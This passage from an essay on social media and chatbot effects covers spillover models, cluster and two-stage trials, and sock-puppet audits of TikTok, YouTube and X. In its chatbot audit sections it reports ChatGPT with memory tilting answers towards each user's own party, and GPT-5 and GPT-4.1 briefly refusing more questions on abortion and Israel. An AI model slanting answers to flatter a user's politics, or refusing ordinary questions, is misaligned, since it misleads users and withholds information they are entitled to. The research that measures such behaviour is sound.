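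A bigger trial of the same kind would have the same problem. If half of society were in the treatment group and γ were 0.5, the treatment group would move by 0.045 SD and the control group by 0.015 SD. The difference would still be 0.03 SD, because in this model everyone responds to the same average.

The total effect can even have the opposite sign, but only if exposing many people triggers a response that exposing a few does not. γ alone can't reverse the sign, since a negative γ, where people react against the majority, only shrinks the effect. Suppose landlords notice the national mood shifting and pay for a campaign that lowers everyone's support by 0.05 SD. The total effect is then (0.03 − 0.05) ÷ (1 − 0.5) = −0.04 SD. A small trial would still find +0.03, because a few thousand people with a different feed wouldn't provoke a campaign.

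Researchers rarely know γ, and when it is high, a small difference in γ changes the total a lot. If β is 0.03 SD, the total is 0.20 SD when γ is 0.85 and 0.60 SD when γ is 0.95.

Comparing friends doesn't reveal γ. A tenant and her friends may agree about rent control because they persuaded each other, because people choose friends similar to themselves, or because the same landlord raised all their rents. Breza's *Field Experiments, Social Networks, and Development* gives similarity and shared experience as reasons social influence is so hard to measure. The economist Charles Manski described a further difficulty, the reflection problem. The tenant and her friends influence each other, so their average view partly reflects her own.

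Researchers can get around this by randomly changing some people's exposure and then measuring their friends. Facebook did this in 2010 with a message that let American users announce that they had voted and see how many others had. *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (Bak-Coleman, Lewandowsky and colleagues, 2025) reports that the message produced about 60,000 extra votes directly and another 280,000 through users' friends. The total was 5.7 times the direct effect, which corresponds to a γ of about 0.82 in the model. But this figure can't simply be applied to preferences, because turnout is behaviour and a message about who has voted may spread more easily than an opinion on housing.

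### How influence reaches people who aren't exposed

Most directly, friends pass on what they have seen. Felton points out that a teenager who quits social media may still see posts on her friends' phones. Friends and colleagues also set norms. If most of a tenant's colleagues begin to treat rent control as common sense, she may come to agree without reading any of the posts that convinced them.

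Politicians, news organisations and professional creators also respond to what platforms reward, and their output reaches people who have never had an account. Bak-Coleman and colleagues cite a study in which Frimer found a 23 percent rise in incivility among American politicians on Twitter and attributed it partly to the positive feedback their uncivil tweets received. Felton suggests that newspapers may publish more bad news if it spreads further on social media, and this change in coverage would affect all their readers. Munger thinks this feedback from audiences to producers is by far the largest effect of social media. *Scalable Network-Aware Experiment Design for Two-Sided Marketplaces* (2026) reports that LinkedIn has seen viewers' feedback change what creators do.

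A former employee of a social media company describes how a trial can miss the ways people influence one another (squidgetx, in *More on experimental equilibrium effects*). The company stopped ranking posts for a small share of users for a few weeks. These users spent less time on the platform and skipped more posts, and the company concluded in an internal report that ranking was good for users. But ranking had already changed what people posted. When an algorithm hides dull posts, people can publish many of them without penalty. The users without ranking saw those posts, many of which might not have existed if the platform had never ranked anything. The account is anonymous and gives no figures, but the argument would apply to any short trial that switches ranking off for a few people.

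Chatbots add another channel of influence, because people who never use them still read text they wrote. Someone who avoids AI may sign a petition that a chatbot drafted or argue with a neighbour whose comment a chatbot edited. Wang and colleagues found that even comments classed as human became less hostile, which might be an effect of this kind, but the size of such effects is largely unknown. A trial that pays people to give up ChatGPT can't measure them, because both groups still read AI-written text.

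### Users who want everyone to quit

One experiment found that the value people place on a platform can change sign. In *Product market traps in social media*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026) asked more than 1,000 American college students how much four weeks of TikTok or Instagram were worth to them. To encourage honest answers, the researchers said they would later draw a sum at random and offer it only to students whose answers implied they would accept it.

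The table shows the average values. A negative number means that people would pay to be rid of the platform.

| Whose valuation, and of what | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Users: keeping access while others carry on as usual | $55 | $47 |
| Users: keeping access while other participants on campus are asked to quit | $39 | $37 |
| Users: having the platform on campus at all | −$24 | −$6 |
| Users and non-users: having the platform on campus at all | −$43 | −$9 |

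If Bursztyn and colleagues had asked students only about quitting alone, as researchers usually do in deactivation experiments, they would have concluded that TikTok benefits the average user by $55 a month. But the same users would pay $24 to have all participants at their university, including themselves, go without it. Among users who wished the platform didn't exist, 76 percent on Instagram and 40 percent on TikTok said they kept using it mainly for fear of missing out. The researchers call this a product market trap. Google Maps and similar apps don't seem to create one, since only 5 percent of the students would prefer a world without Maps.

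The result is less clear-cut for individuals than for averages. Sixty percent of TikTok users put a negative value on having it on campus, but only 46 percent of Instagram users did. When asked directly, 33 percent of TikTok users said they would prefer a world without it. Some may have liked a month off together without wanting the app to disappear. College students are also unusually heavy users with dense social circles, so the trap may be weaker for older people.

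The experiment gives researchers studying preference drift a reason to be careful about inferring what people want from what they do. If TikTok use on a campus doubled, students might have joined because their friends did, while wanting it only as much as before, or even less.

### Can randomised trials say anything about society?

Bak-Coleman and colleagues include spillovers in a broader critique of social media trials. They argue that societies are complex systems, so researchers can't infer the behaviour of the whole by adding up effects on separate individuals. Polarisation, for example, concerns how groups relate to each other.

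They also argue that effects may not reverse when the cause stops, and they think the experiment on X's feed illustrates this. They add that feedback can make early results misleading. For example, smokers who quit for two weeks become irritable and gain weight, so a short trial would make smoking look good for them.

On this view, the small effects in the 2020 Facebook experiments may often result from designs that bias estimates towards zero, partly because participants' friends kept their ordinary feeds. Bak-Coleman and colleagues call such problems "fundamental barriers" to causal inference rather than ordinary limitations. The academics who ran the experiments had partly conceded the point. Munger quotes them as writing that their design "cannot speak to 'general equilibrium' effects", meaning the effects of changing everyone's feed at once.

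Felton agrees that individual trials are a poor test of what mass adoption did, but defends them as useful to a person deciding whether to quit or a parent deciding whether to let a child join. Felton adds that randomisation protects against hidden differences between users and non-users, and that observational studies can't guarantee this protection. Most observational studies also compare individuals, so they too are a poor test of mass adoption. Bak-Coleman and colleagues accept that trials are useful for personal decisions and for testing specific changes to a platform.

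Individual trials can also put an upper limit on the total effect. In the model, if the direct effect β is zero, the total is zero whatever the spillover γ. The experiment that removed political ads ruled out effects on opinions of Trump larger than 0.024 SD. If γ were 0.5, that result would also rule out a total effect above 0.048 SD, but a γ of 0.9 would allow up to 0.24 SD. Cunningham's much larger estimate of social media's total effect rests partly on spillovers, which also need a direct effect to multiply.

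But these limits don't cover influence that bypasses a person's own feed. If a platform makes politicians ruder, both the treatment and control groups hear them, so β could be zero even if the platform changes the whole country. The critique is a good reason not to conclude from a null result that platforms had no effect, but it isn't evidence that they had a large one. Showing that would require a design that can detect such effects.

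### Randomising groups of friends

In one such design, researchers randomize groups of connected people instead of individuals. *Graph cluster randomization* (2013) introduced a version for social networks. An algorithm divides the network into clusters of people who interact mostly with each other, and everyone in a cluster gets the same feed. Friends then influence one another much as they would if the whole society got that feed.

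Facebook has used cluster randomisation for many of its own product tests. Karrer and colleagues describe how the company randomises some people by cluster and others individually. If people didn't influence one another, a person would respond to a new feature in the same way whether or not her friends had it, so a difference between the two sets of results reveals spillover. They found substantial spillovers in several tests. The clusters are never perfect, because friendships cross their borders and change over time. The academics and Meta randomised individuals in the 2020 election studies, although cluster randomisation already existed.

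A recent trial in Indonesia used households as clusters. Yaputra (2026), in *Survey Reveals Impact of Social Media on Mental Health*, reports that researchers randomly divided 1,502 social media users into three groups. One group quit for a month alone, another was asked to quit with their whole household, and the third carried on as usual. Both quitting groups reported better mental health than the third. Felton describes the results as suggestive evidence that quitting together has a larger effect per person, but notes that only about 33 percent of the other household members complied. Household clusters also leave out most of a person's friends.

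Clusters need many more participants, because people in the same cluster resemble each other and so each additional one provides less new information. The required sample grows by a factor of:

1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the number of people in a cluster and ρ is the share of the variation in answers that lies between clusters. With 1,000 people per cluster and a ρ of only 0.01, the factor is about 11.

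An individual trial would need about 17,400 people per group to detect a direct effect of 0.03 SD. If γ is 0.5 and all social influence stays within clusters, the effect in a cluster trial doubles to 0.06 SD, but detecting it still requires about 48,000 people per group. If most influence crosses cluster borders, the effect stays close to 0.03 SD and the required number approaches 191,000 per group.

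The 2020 trial paid people $150 each to stay off Facebook for six weeks. At that rate, paying 48,000 people would cost $7.2 million. They might accept less if their friends were quitting too, as the students did for TikTok and Instagram.

### Varying how many people are exposed

In a two-stage trial, researchers first randomise what share of each community to treat, and then who within the community gets the treatment. Enríquez, Larreguy and colleagues, in *Mass Political Information on Social Media*, used this design in 128 Mexican municipalities before the 2018 local elections. A non-profit bought Facebook ads telling voters how much irregular spending federal auditors had found in their municipality. The ads targeted none of the electorate in some municipalities, 20 percent in others and 80 percent in the rest, and the neighbourhoods targeted within a municipality were chosen at random.

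Where the ads reported little or no irregular spending, the mayor's party gained votes. In targeted neighbourhoods, it gained 2 to 3 percentage points if the ads covered 20 percent of the municipality, and 7 to 8 points if they covered 80 percent. People in targeted neighbourhoods had seen the ads about equally often at both levels of coverage, so the difference came from how many others had been targeted. In neighbourhoods without ads, the party gained almost as much as in targeted ones when coverage was 80 percent, and hardly anything when it was 20 percent.

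Only about 15 percent of targeted adults watched at least three seconds of an ad. If the ads had changed only those viewers' votes, roughly half of them would have had to switch to produce a gain of 7 to 8 points, which is hard to believe. Enríquez and colleagues conclude that most of the effect came from voters influencing one another. The effect was larger where more residents were friends on Facebook, and the researchers found no sign that politicians or news media had reacted to the ads.

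A trial that targeted scattered individuals would have missed most of this. But the ads supplied news about a mayor's honesty, so they probably changed beliefs more than wants. Partisan ads might have smaller effects.

### Randomising whole regions or weeks

Even a treated town shares its national newspapers and parties with untreated ones. To include their responses, researchers would have to randomise whole regions or countries, and there are few of those. Suppose a company launched a chatbot in 10 randomly chosen regions and held it back in 10 others for two years. If support for rent control normally drifts apart between regions by about 0.05 SD over that time, the smallest effect the trial would usually detect is:

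2.8 × 0.05 × √(2 ÷ 10) ≈ 0.063 SD

Surveying more people in each region wouldn't help. Detecting an effect of 0.03 SD would take about 88 regions, more than there are American states, and the company would give up two years of revenue in half of them.

Another way is to treat an entire country in some weeks and not in others. Gary King, Benjamin Schneer and Ariel White did this with news in *How the News Media Activate Public Expression and Influence National Agendas*. They recruited 48 mostly small American media outlets. Small groups of these outlets published articles on an agreed policy area, such as immigration, on dates the researchers chose at random. Over the following week, Americans wrote 13,166 more Twitter posts about that policy area than expected. This was 62.7 percent of a normal day's volume, or about 9 percent of a normal week's. According to the Harvard Gazette, the articles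 could also shift the balance of opinion in the national conversation by several percentage points.

The design captures responses across the whole country, but it works only for effects that fade before the next comparison week. Slow drift would carry over from treated weeks into untreated ones, so comparing the two would not reveal it. The experiment also measured what people said in public, and an article may prompt people to voice opinions they already held.

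### Simulating a society

When no experiment is large enough, researchers can simulate how people influence one another with and without the technology. Bak-Coleman and colleagues describe a model of how falsehoods spread, fitted to data from the 2020 American election. Trials had shown that community notes, which are fact-checks written by users, make people less likely to share a false post. The model predicted that the notes would barely reduce the number of people who saw falsehoods, because influential accounts spread them widely before a note appeared. Later data from Twitter supported the prediction. The trials had made the notes look more powerful than they were, so trials on individuals can overestimate an effect as well as underestimate it.

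Simulations cost little and can test policies that no company would try. *Open Platform Field Experiments* (2026) says they are less realistic because they rely on simplified users and networks. Researchers could check the model of falsehoods against records of what people shared, but few comparable records exist of what people want. A simulated society with γ set to 0.9 will turn a direct effect of 0.03 SD into 0.30 SD, but that result follows from the programmer's choice of γ, and researchers would still need a field experiment to find out whether 0.9 is right.

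## In which direction do recommenders and chatbots push?

A survey is more convincing evidence of drift if researchers predicted the direction beforehand. To do that, they need to know which way a system leans. For example, if a feed shows many posts in favour of tighter immigration rules but shows posts from both sides of the housing debate equally, they can predict that its users will become more supportive of tighter immigration rules but won't change their views on housing.

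Researchers audit a system to find out which way it leans. They give it controlled inputs, record its outputs and look for patterns, usually without seeing its code.

### Building an artificial user

In a sock-puppet audit, researchers set up fake accounts and record what a platform shows them. *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections* (Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues, 2026) reports one of the largest.

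Each week from late April to early November 2024, researchers opened 21 TikTok accounts, each on its own phone, with a common American name and an age between 22 and 24. They set false GPS coordinates and routed the phones' traffic through the team's servers so that TikTok would place each account in New York, Texas or Georgia.

Most accounts then spent a day watching up to 400 videos from channels that supported one party. The researchers matched the Democratic and Republican channels on followers and likes so that neither side's training videos would be more popular. Three accounts a week skipped the training and served as a neutral comparison.

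For the next six days, each account watched up to 1,200 videos that TikTok recommended. Accounts with opposite training ran in the same states and weeks, so local content and news events affected both. The researchers then wiped the phones and started again. According to Springer Nature Communities' *Auditing TikTok’s Algorithm During the Most Consequential Election of Our Lives*, only 323 of 567 attempts produced usable data, because phones lost their connection or TikTok identified accounts as bots.

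Finally, three language models classified each video as supporting a party, attacking one or doing neither, and the audit used the majority label. The models were given English transcripts, which only 23 percent of the distinct videos had, so the audit missed political messages in images or music.

Some audits also check that the training worked, because the algorithm could look unbiased if it didn't. *Auditing Algorithmic Personalization in TikTok Comment Sections* (2026) describes such a check on 25 trained accounts. TikTok plays videos automatically, and watching one may change later recommendations, so the researchers collected the recommended videos in a way that didn't register as watching.

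### What TikTok showed each side

Accounts trained on Republican videos received about 11.5 percent more content from their own side than accounts trained on Democratic videos did. The Democratic accounts received about 7.5 percent more content from the other side, and most of it attacked Democrats. Democratic accounts saw attacks on their own party at a rate of 14.2 percent, compared with 5.8 percent for Republican accounts. Both rarely saw praise for the opposing party, at rates of 2.9 and 2.3 percent.

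Popularity doesn't seem to explain the gap. Ibrahim and colleagues built 48 models of a feed that selects videos only by public measures such as likes, comments and follower counts, and all of them predicted a smaller Republican skew than the one observed. But TikTok also has engagement data that outsiders can't see. Eight of the 12 Democratic sources of training videos were officeholders, while the Republican sources were more often independent creators. TikTok may have responded to that difference instead of to party.

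Accounts on both sides received more content from their own side as the election approached, and the increase was larger for Republican accounts. Because every account was new, this trend must come from changes in TikTok or in the videos people posted, not from TikTok learning more about a user. The audit can't show how a feed changes for someone who has used TikTok for years.

### Separating the algorithm from the user

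On YouTube, researchers have tried to find out how much of what people watch is due to the algorithm and how much to their own choices. Haroon, Wojcieszak and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing YouTube’s recommendation system for ideologically congenial, extreme, and problematic recommendations*, trained about 100,000 accounts, each on 100 videos from one of five political positions between very left and very right. To score a video, they looked at who had shared it on Twitter, and counted how many well-known figures on the left (L) and the right (R) those people followed:

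slant = (R − L) ÷ (R + L)

If the people sharing a video follow 30 figures on the right and 10 on the left, the video's slant is (30 − 10) ÷ 40 = +0.5.

The first video on the homepage matched the account's position 58.0 percent of the time for very-left accounts and 65.5 percent for very-right ones. Accounts trained on moderate videos got a right or very-right video first 44.4 percent of the time and a moderate one 30.1 percent.

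The accounts then watched 20 "up next" recommendations in a row. The partisan videos became only slightly more extreme, moving from −0.75 to −0.79 for very-left accounts and from +0.77 to +0.79 for very-right ones. The share of recommendations from conspiratorial, extremist or similar channels rose from 1.2 to 2.5 percent over the first ten steps. About 36 percent of accounts encountered at least one such recommendation.

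These accounts accepted every recommendation, which real people don't do. Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023), in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, therefore based their accounts on the viewing histories of real people. Four bots watched the same 60 videos that a particular person had watched, so YouTube had the same information about all four. One bot then watched that person's next 60 videos. The other three followed a fixed rule, such as always choosing the top recommendation. The researchers then calculated:

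user's contribution = partisanship of the person's own videos − partisanship of the recommended videos

A positive result means the person chose more partisan videos than the algorithm would have supplied. The difference was small for people who mostly watched moderate content, but large and positive for heavy viewers of far-right videos. A further experiment gave similar results for the far left. Each additional far-right video in the first 60 increased the difference by 0.002 to 0.003 points. Thirty would increase it by 0.06 to 0.09 points, about one standard deviation of the scores the researchers gave to videos.

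Hosseinmardi and colleagues also had bots switch from far-right to moderate videos. Far-right recommendations almost disappeared from the sidebar within about 30 videos, but some still appeared on the homepage after 90.

Researchers who used bots to copy real users' viewing histories concluded that YouTube's recommender, if anything, moderates what people watch. But their method has a serious gap for research on preference drift, because those users were already on YouTube and could click on its recommendations. If years of recommendations had given a man his taste for far-right channels, the method would attribute that taste to him rather than to the recommender. The bots also compressed months of viewing into two or three days.

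The two YouTube audits may be compatible. *The Amplification Paradox in Recommender Systems* (Horta Ribeiro, Veselovsky and West, 2023) simulated 600 users and a recommender that suggests what similar users have watched. When users picked recommendations at random, extreme videos became more common. For users who started with one far-right video, the far-right share of recommendations rose from about 13 to 17 percent in 20 steps. When users picked according to their tastes, they watched fewer extreme videos than they would have chosen from the full catalogue without a recommender.

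Both results arise because few people want extreme videos. Most users ignore them when they appear, so the recommender learns to show them less. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues note that the same might happen with other niche topics, such as Japanese carpentry. But the simulation keeps users' tastes fixed, so it can't show whether recommendations would eventually change them.

### Does X lean to the right?

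X users can compare the algorithmic feed with a feed of the accounts they follow, which provides a convenient baseline. In *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026) ran 1,120 accounts for 24 days, starting on election day in November 2024. A language model controlled each account, using a description of a fictional person's background and politics to decide whether that person would like a post, follow its author, read the replies or move on.

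The algorithmic feed contained more toxic, polarising and right-leaning posts than the chronological one. It increased right-leaning content for both left-leaning and right-leaning accounts. It did not significantly increase left-leaning content overall, and reduced it for right-leaning accounts.

Morosini and colleagues ran 80 accounts on X and compared those that shared a fictional persona but showed X a different age, gender or location. This separates the algorithm's response to who users are from its response to what they do. On average the changes made little difference, but the same change could increase a type of content for one persona and reduce it for another.

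In *Auditing Political Exposure Bias*, Ye, Luceri and Ferrara (2024) studied posts from accounts that users don't follow. A chronological feed contains no such posts, so they used politically balanced accounts as the baseline. Over six weeks around the same election, their 120 accounts collected more than 9 million posts. Left-leaning and right-leaning accounts both saw more posts from their own side and fewer from the other than the balanced accounts did. New accounts that followed nobody saw mostly right-leaning political content.

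In Germany, X's algorithm over-represented populist parties on both the left and the right. For *Political Biases on X before the 2025 German Federal Election*, Prama, Bagchi and colleagues (2025) created two accounts that followed 64 politicians, seven to nine from each of eight parties. The far-right AfD wrote 15.2 percent of the politicians' posts in January 2025 but accounted for 37.9 percent of their appearances in the algorithmic feed. The left-wing populist BSW wrote 1.4 percent of the posts and accounted for 10.6 percent of appearances, while the governing Social Democrats wrote 12.5 percent and accounted for about 1 percent.

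AfD posts also attracted more likes, which explains some of their prominence. After adjusting for engagement, Prama and colleagues still found that AfD and BSW posts appeared more often than expected, but their model explained only 7 percent of the variation between posts. Engagement is also hard to adjust for, because posts collect more likes when the algorithm promotes them.

X has published much of its recommender's code, but not enough to show why the feed leans as it does. Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *A Code-Level Audit of X*, traced the path of posts through roughly 615,000 lines of code, working back from the user's timeline. They found 13 places where the running system depends on a model, service, list or setting that X had not released. The parts that filter and rank posts are among the hardest to inspect, and both now use X's language model, Grok.

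### Why audits disagree

Audits can reach opposite conclusions about the same feed because they compare it with different things. For example, 30 percent of the posts in a woman's algorithmic feed might be right-leaning. The algorithm amplifies the right compared with her chronological feed, which has 25 percent, but moderates what she sees compared with the 40 percent she would have picked herself.

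| Audit | Baseline | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Haroon and colleagues, YouTube | Accounts with other political training | Mostly own-side videos, with a tilt to the right |
| Hosseinmardi and colleagues, YouTube | What the same person really watched next | Less partisan than heavy partisans' own choices |
| Ibrahim and colleagues, TikTok | Accounts trained on the other party | More own-side content for Republicans |
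| Morosini and colleagues, X | The chronological feed | More right-leaning content |
| Ye and colleagues, X | Politically balanced accounts | More own-side content, with a right-leaning default |
| Prama and colleagues, X | Each party's share of politicians' posts | More from populist parties |

Different baselines don't explain all the disagreement between audits. A 2023 audit of YouTube by the team that later audited TikTok found a left-leaning skew in the United States, whereas Haroon and colleagues found a tilt to the right. The two YouTube audits may disagree because they trained accounts or scored videos differently, or because the algorithm or the supply of videos changed. An audit's prediction is therefore most reliable for the same platform, country and period, and for people who behave roughly as its accounts did.

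### Auditing a chatbot that knows its user

Chatbot audits often send questions to a model through an API, which lets one program query another. This is cheap and easy to repeat, but it leaves out much of the product people use. ChatGPT, for example, adds hidden instructions, can search the web, and may draw on earlier conversations with the user.

A single left–right score is a poor guide to drift. In *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) asked 43 models about 1,221 congressional bills, 1,749 Supreme Court cases and 46 survey questions, and compared their answers with those of American politicians, judges and voters. Many models looked moderate overall only because their strong positions cancelled out. The same model could be to the left of committed Democrats on one subject and to the right of committed Republicans on another. Someone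 relying on the overall score would expect no drift, but views might move left on one issue and right on the other.

In the last days before the 2026 midterms, Princeton researchers audited ChatGPT through the accounts of 160 recruited users in five states with competitive Senate races. For the Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), a browser extension sent the same questions through each account, twice with memory on and twice with it off. The questions covered the candidates' positions, the current administration, local election news and whom to vote for. Two language models then rated each answer from −3 (favours the Democratic side) to +3 (favours the Republican side), with no indication of which answers had used memory.

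The researchers asked every question twice in each setting because ChatGPT's answers vary even when nothing has changed. The difference in slant between an answer with memory and one without was 0.12 SD larger than the difference between two answers without memory. That is about 0.1 points on the seven-point scale.

Turning on memory moved ChatGPT's answers 0.10 SD towards the user's own party on average. If the shift was the same size for both parties, the answers given to Democrats and Republicans moved 0.20 SD further apart. The slant was subtle, and ChatGPT recommended a candidate outright in only 2 of 576 answers to questions about voting, both with memory on. The sources and tone hardly differed, so the slant seems to come from which points the answers emphasised.

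These preliminary results may understate personalisation. Even with memory off, a model often has access to the user's name and approximate location. Everyone also asked identically worded questions. In ordinary use, a Democrat and a Republican might phrase a question about tariffs differently and get different answers as a result.

### Keeping a continuous record

A single audit can also miss a change that lasts only a few days. Metaxa and Engler describe AI Watchman, a system that asks language models the same questions on hundreds of topics every week. In September 2025, while Texas legislators were debating a bill to restrict abortion pills, GPT-5 began refusing more questions about abortion. A week later its refusal rate was back to normal. The month before, GPT-4.1 may have become much more likely to refuse questions about Israel. Metaxa and Engler think such shifts may reflect company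 policy, but they can't establish the cause from the answers alone.

A continuous record would let researchers match a survey respondent's chatbot use with how the model was answering at the time. The main obstacle is cost. Metaxa and Engler estimate that each question needs 15 to 25 repetitions for a reliable result. Asking five models about 300 topics every week, with 20 repetitions each, would produce 1.56 million answers a year in one language. Because standard questions don't include a user's history, researchers would still need field audits like Princeton's to measure personalisation.

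Researchers need similar records for feeds. For example, Haroon and colleagues built a website that automatically publishes which videos YouTube recommends each day to left, moderate and right accounts.

### Pushing everyone one way or pushing people apart

A system that favours the same side with every user should shift the population's average opinion. If it instead favours the side each user already takes, opinions may spread out while the average stays the same.

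Suppose half a country leans left and half leans right. On a scale from 0 to 10, support for tighter immigration rules averages 4 on the left and 6 on the right, with a standard deviation of 2 within each half. If a feed raises everyone's support by 0.1 points, the national average rises from 5.0 to 5.1. If it pushes each side 0.1 points further in its own direction, their averages become 3.9 and 6.1. The national average stays at 5.0, and the standard deviation for the whole country rises only from 2.24 to 2.28.

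To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a push that moves everyone in the same direction, researchers would need about 7,800 people in each of two surveys. To detect a push that moves left and right apart, they would need about 18,000 per survey if they use the overall spread of answers, but only about 6,300 if they compare the gap between left and right before and after the exposure. So if an audit finds that a system favors each user's own side, researchers should measure that gap. They should record people's politics before the exposure, in case it leads some to change sides.

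Real systems may both shift the average view and move the two sides apart. In the audit by Ye and colleagues, X showed partisan accounts more content from their own side, which could move the sides apart. It also gave new accounts a right-leaning default, which could shift the average to the right.

None of these audits shows that a slant changed anyone's mind, because fake accounts have no opinions and the Princeton team measured ChatGPT's answers, not its users' views. Ibrahim and colleagues say their audit doesn't measure effects on attitudes. Predicting drift therefore also requires an assumption about how people respond. The content from the other side that TikTok showed to Democratic accounts was concentrated on immigration, crime and foreign policy. A young Democrat who sees many videos attacking her party over immigration may come to want tighter rules, or she may become angry and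 more loyal to her party. Researchers need to say which response they expect before they look at the survey.

In experiments, people's opinions don't always move in the direction of the slant. Switching on X's algorithm moved opinions in the conservative direction, as the audits would suggest. On the imitation of YouTube, slanted recommendations rarely changed anyone's views. Aldahoul and colleagues also had voters discuss policy with chatbots. Models told to argue for one side shifted attitudes by more than 10 percentage points compared with the same models conversing normally. Without that instruction, the researchers detected no persuasion, and they could rule out even the smallest effect they had decided beforehand would matter.
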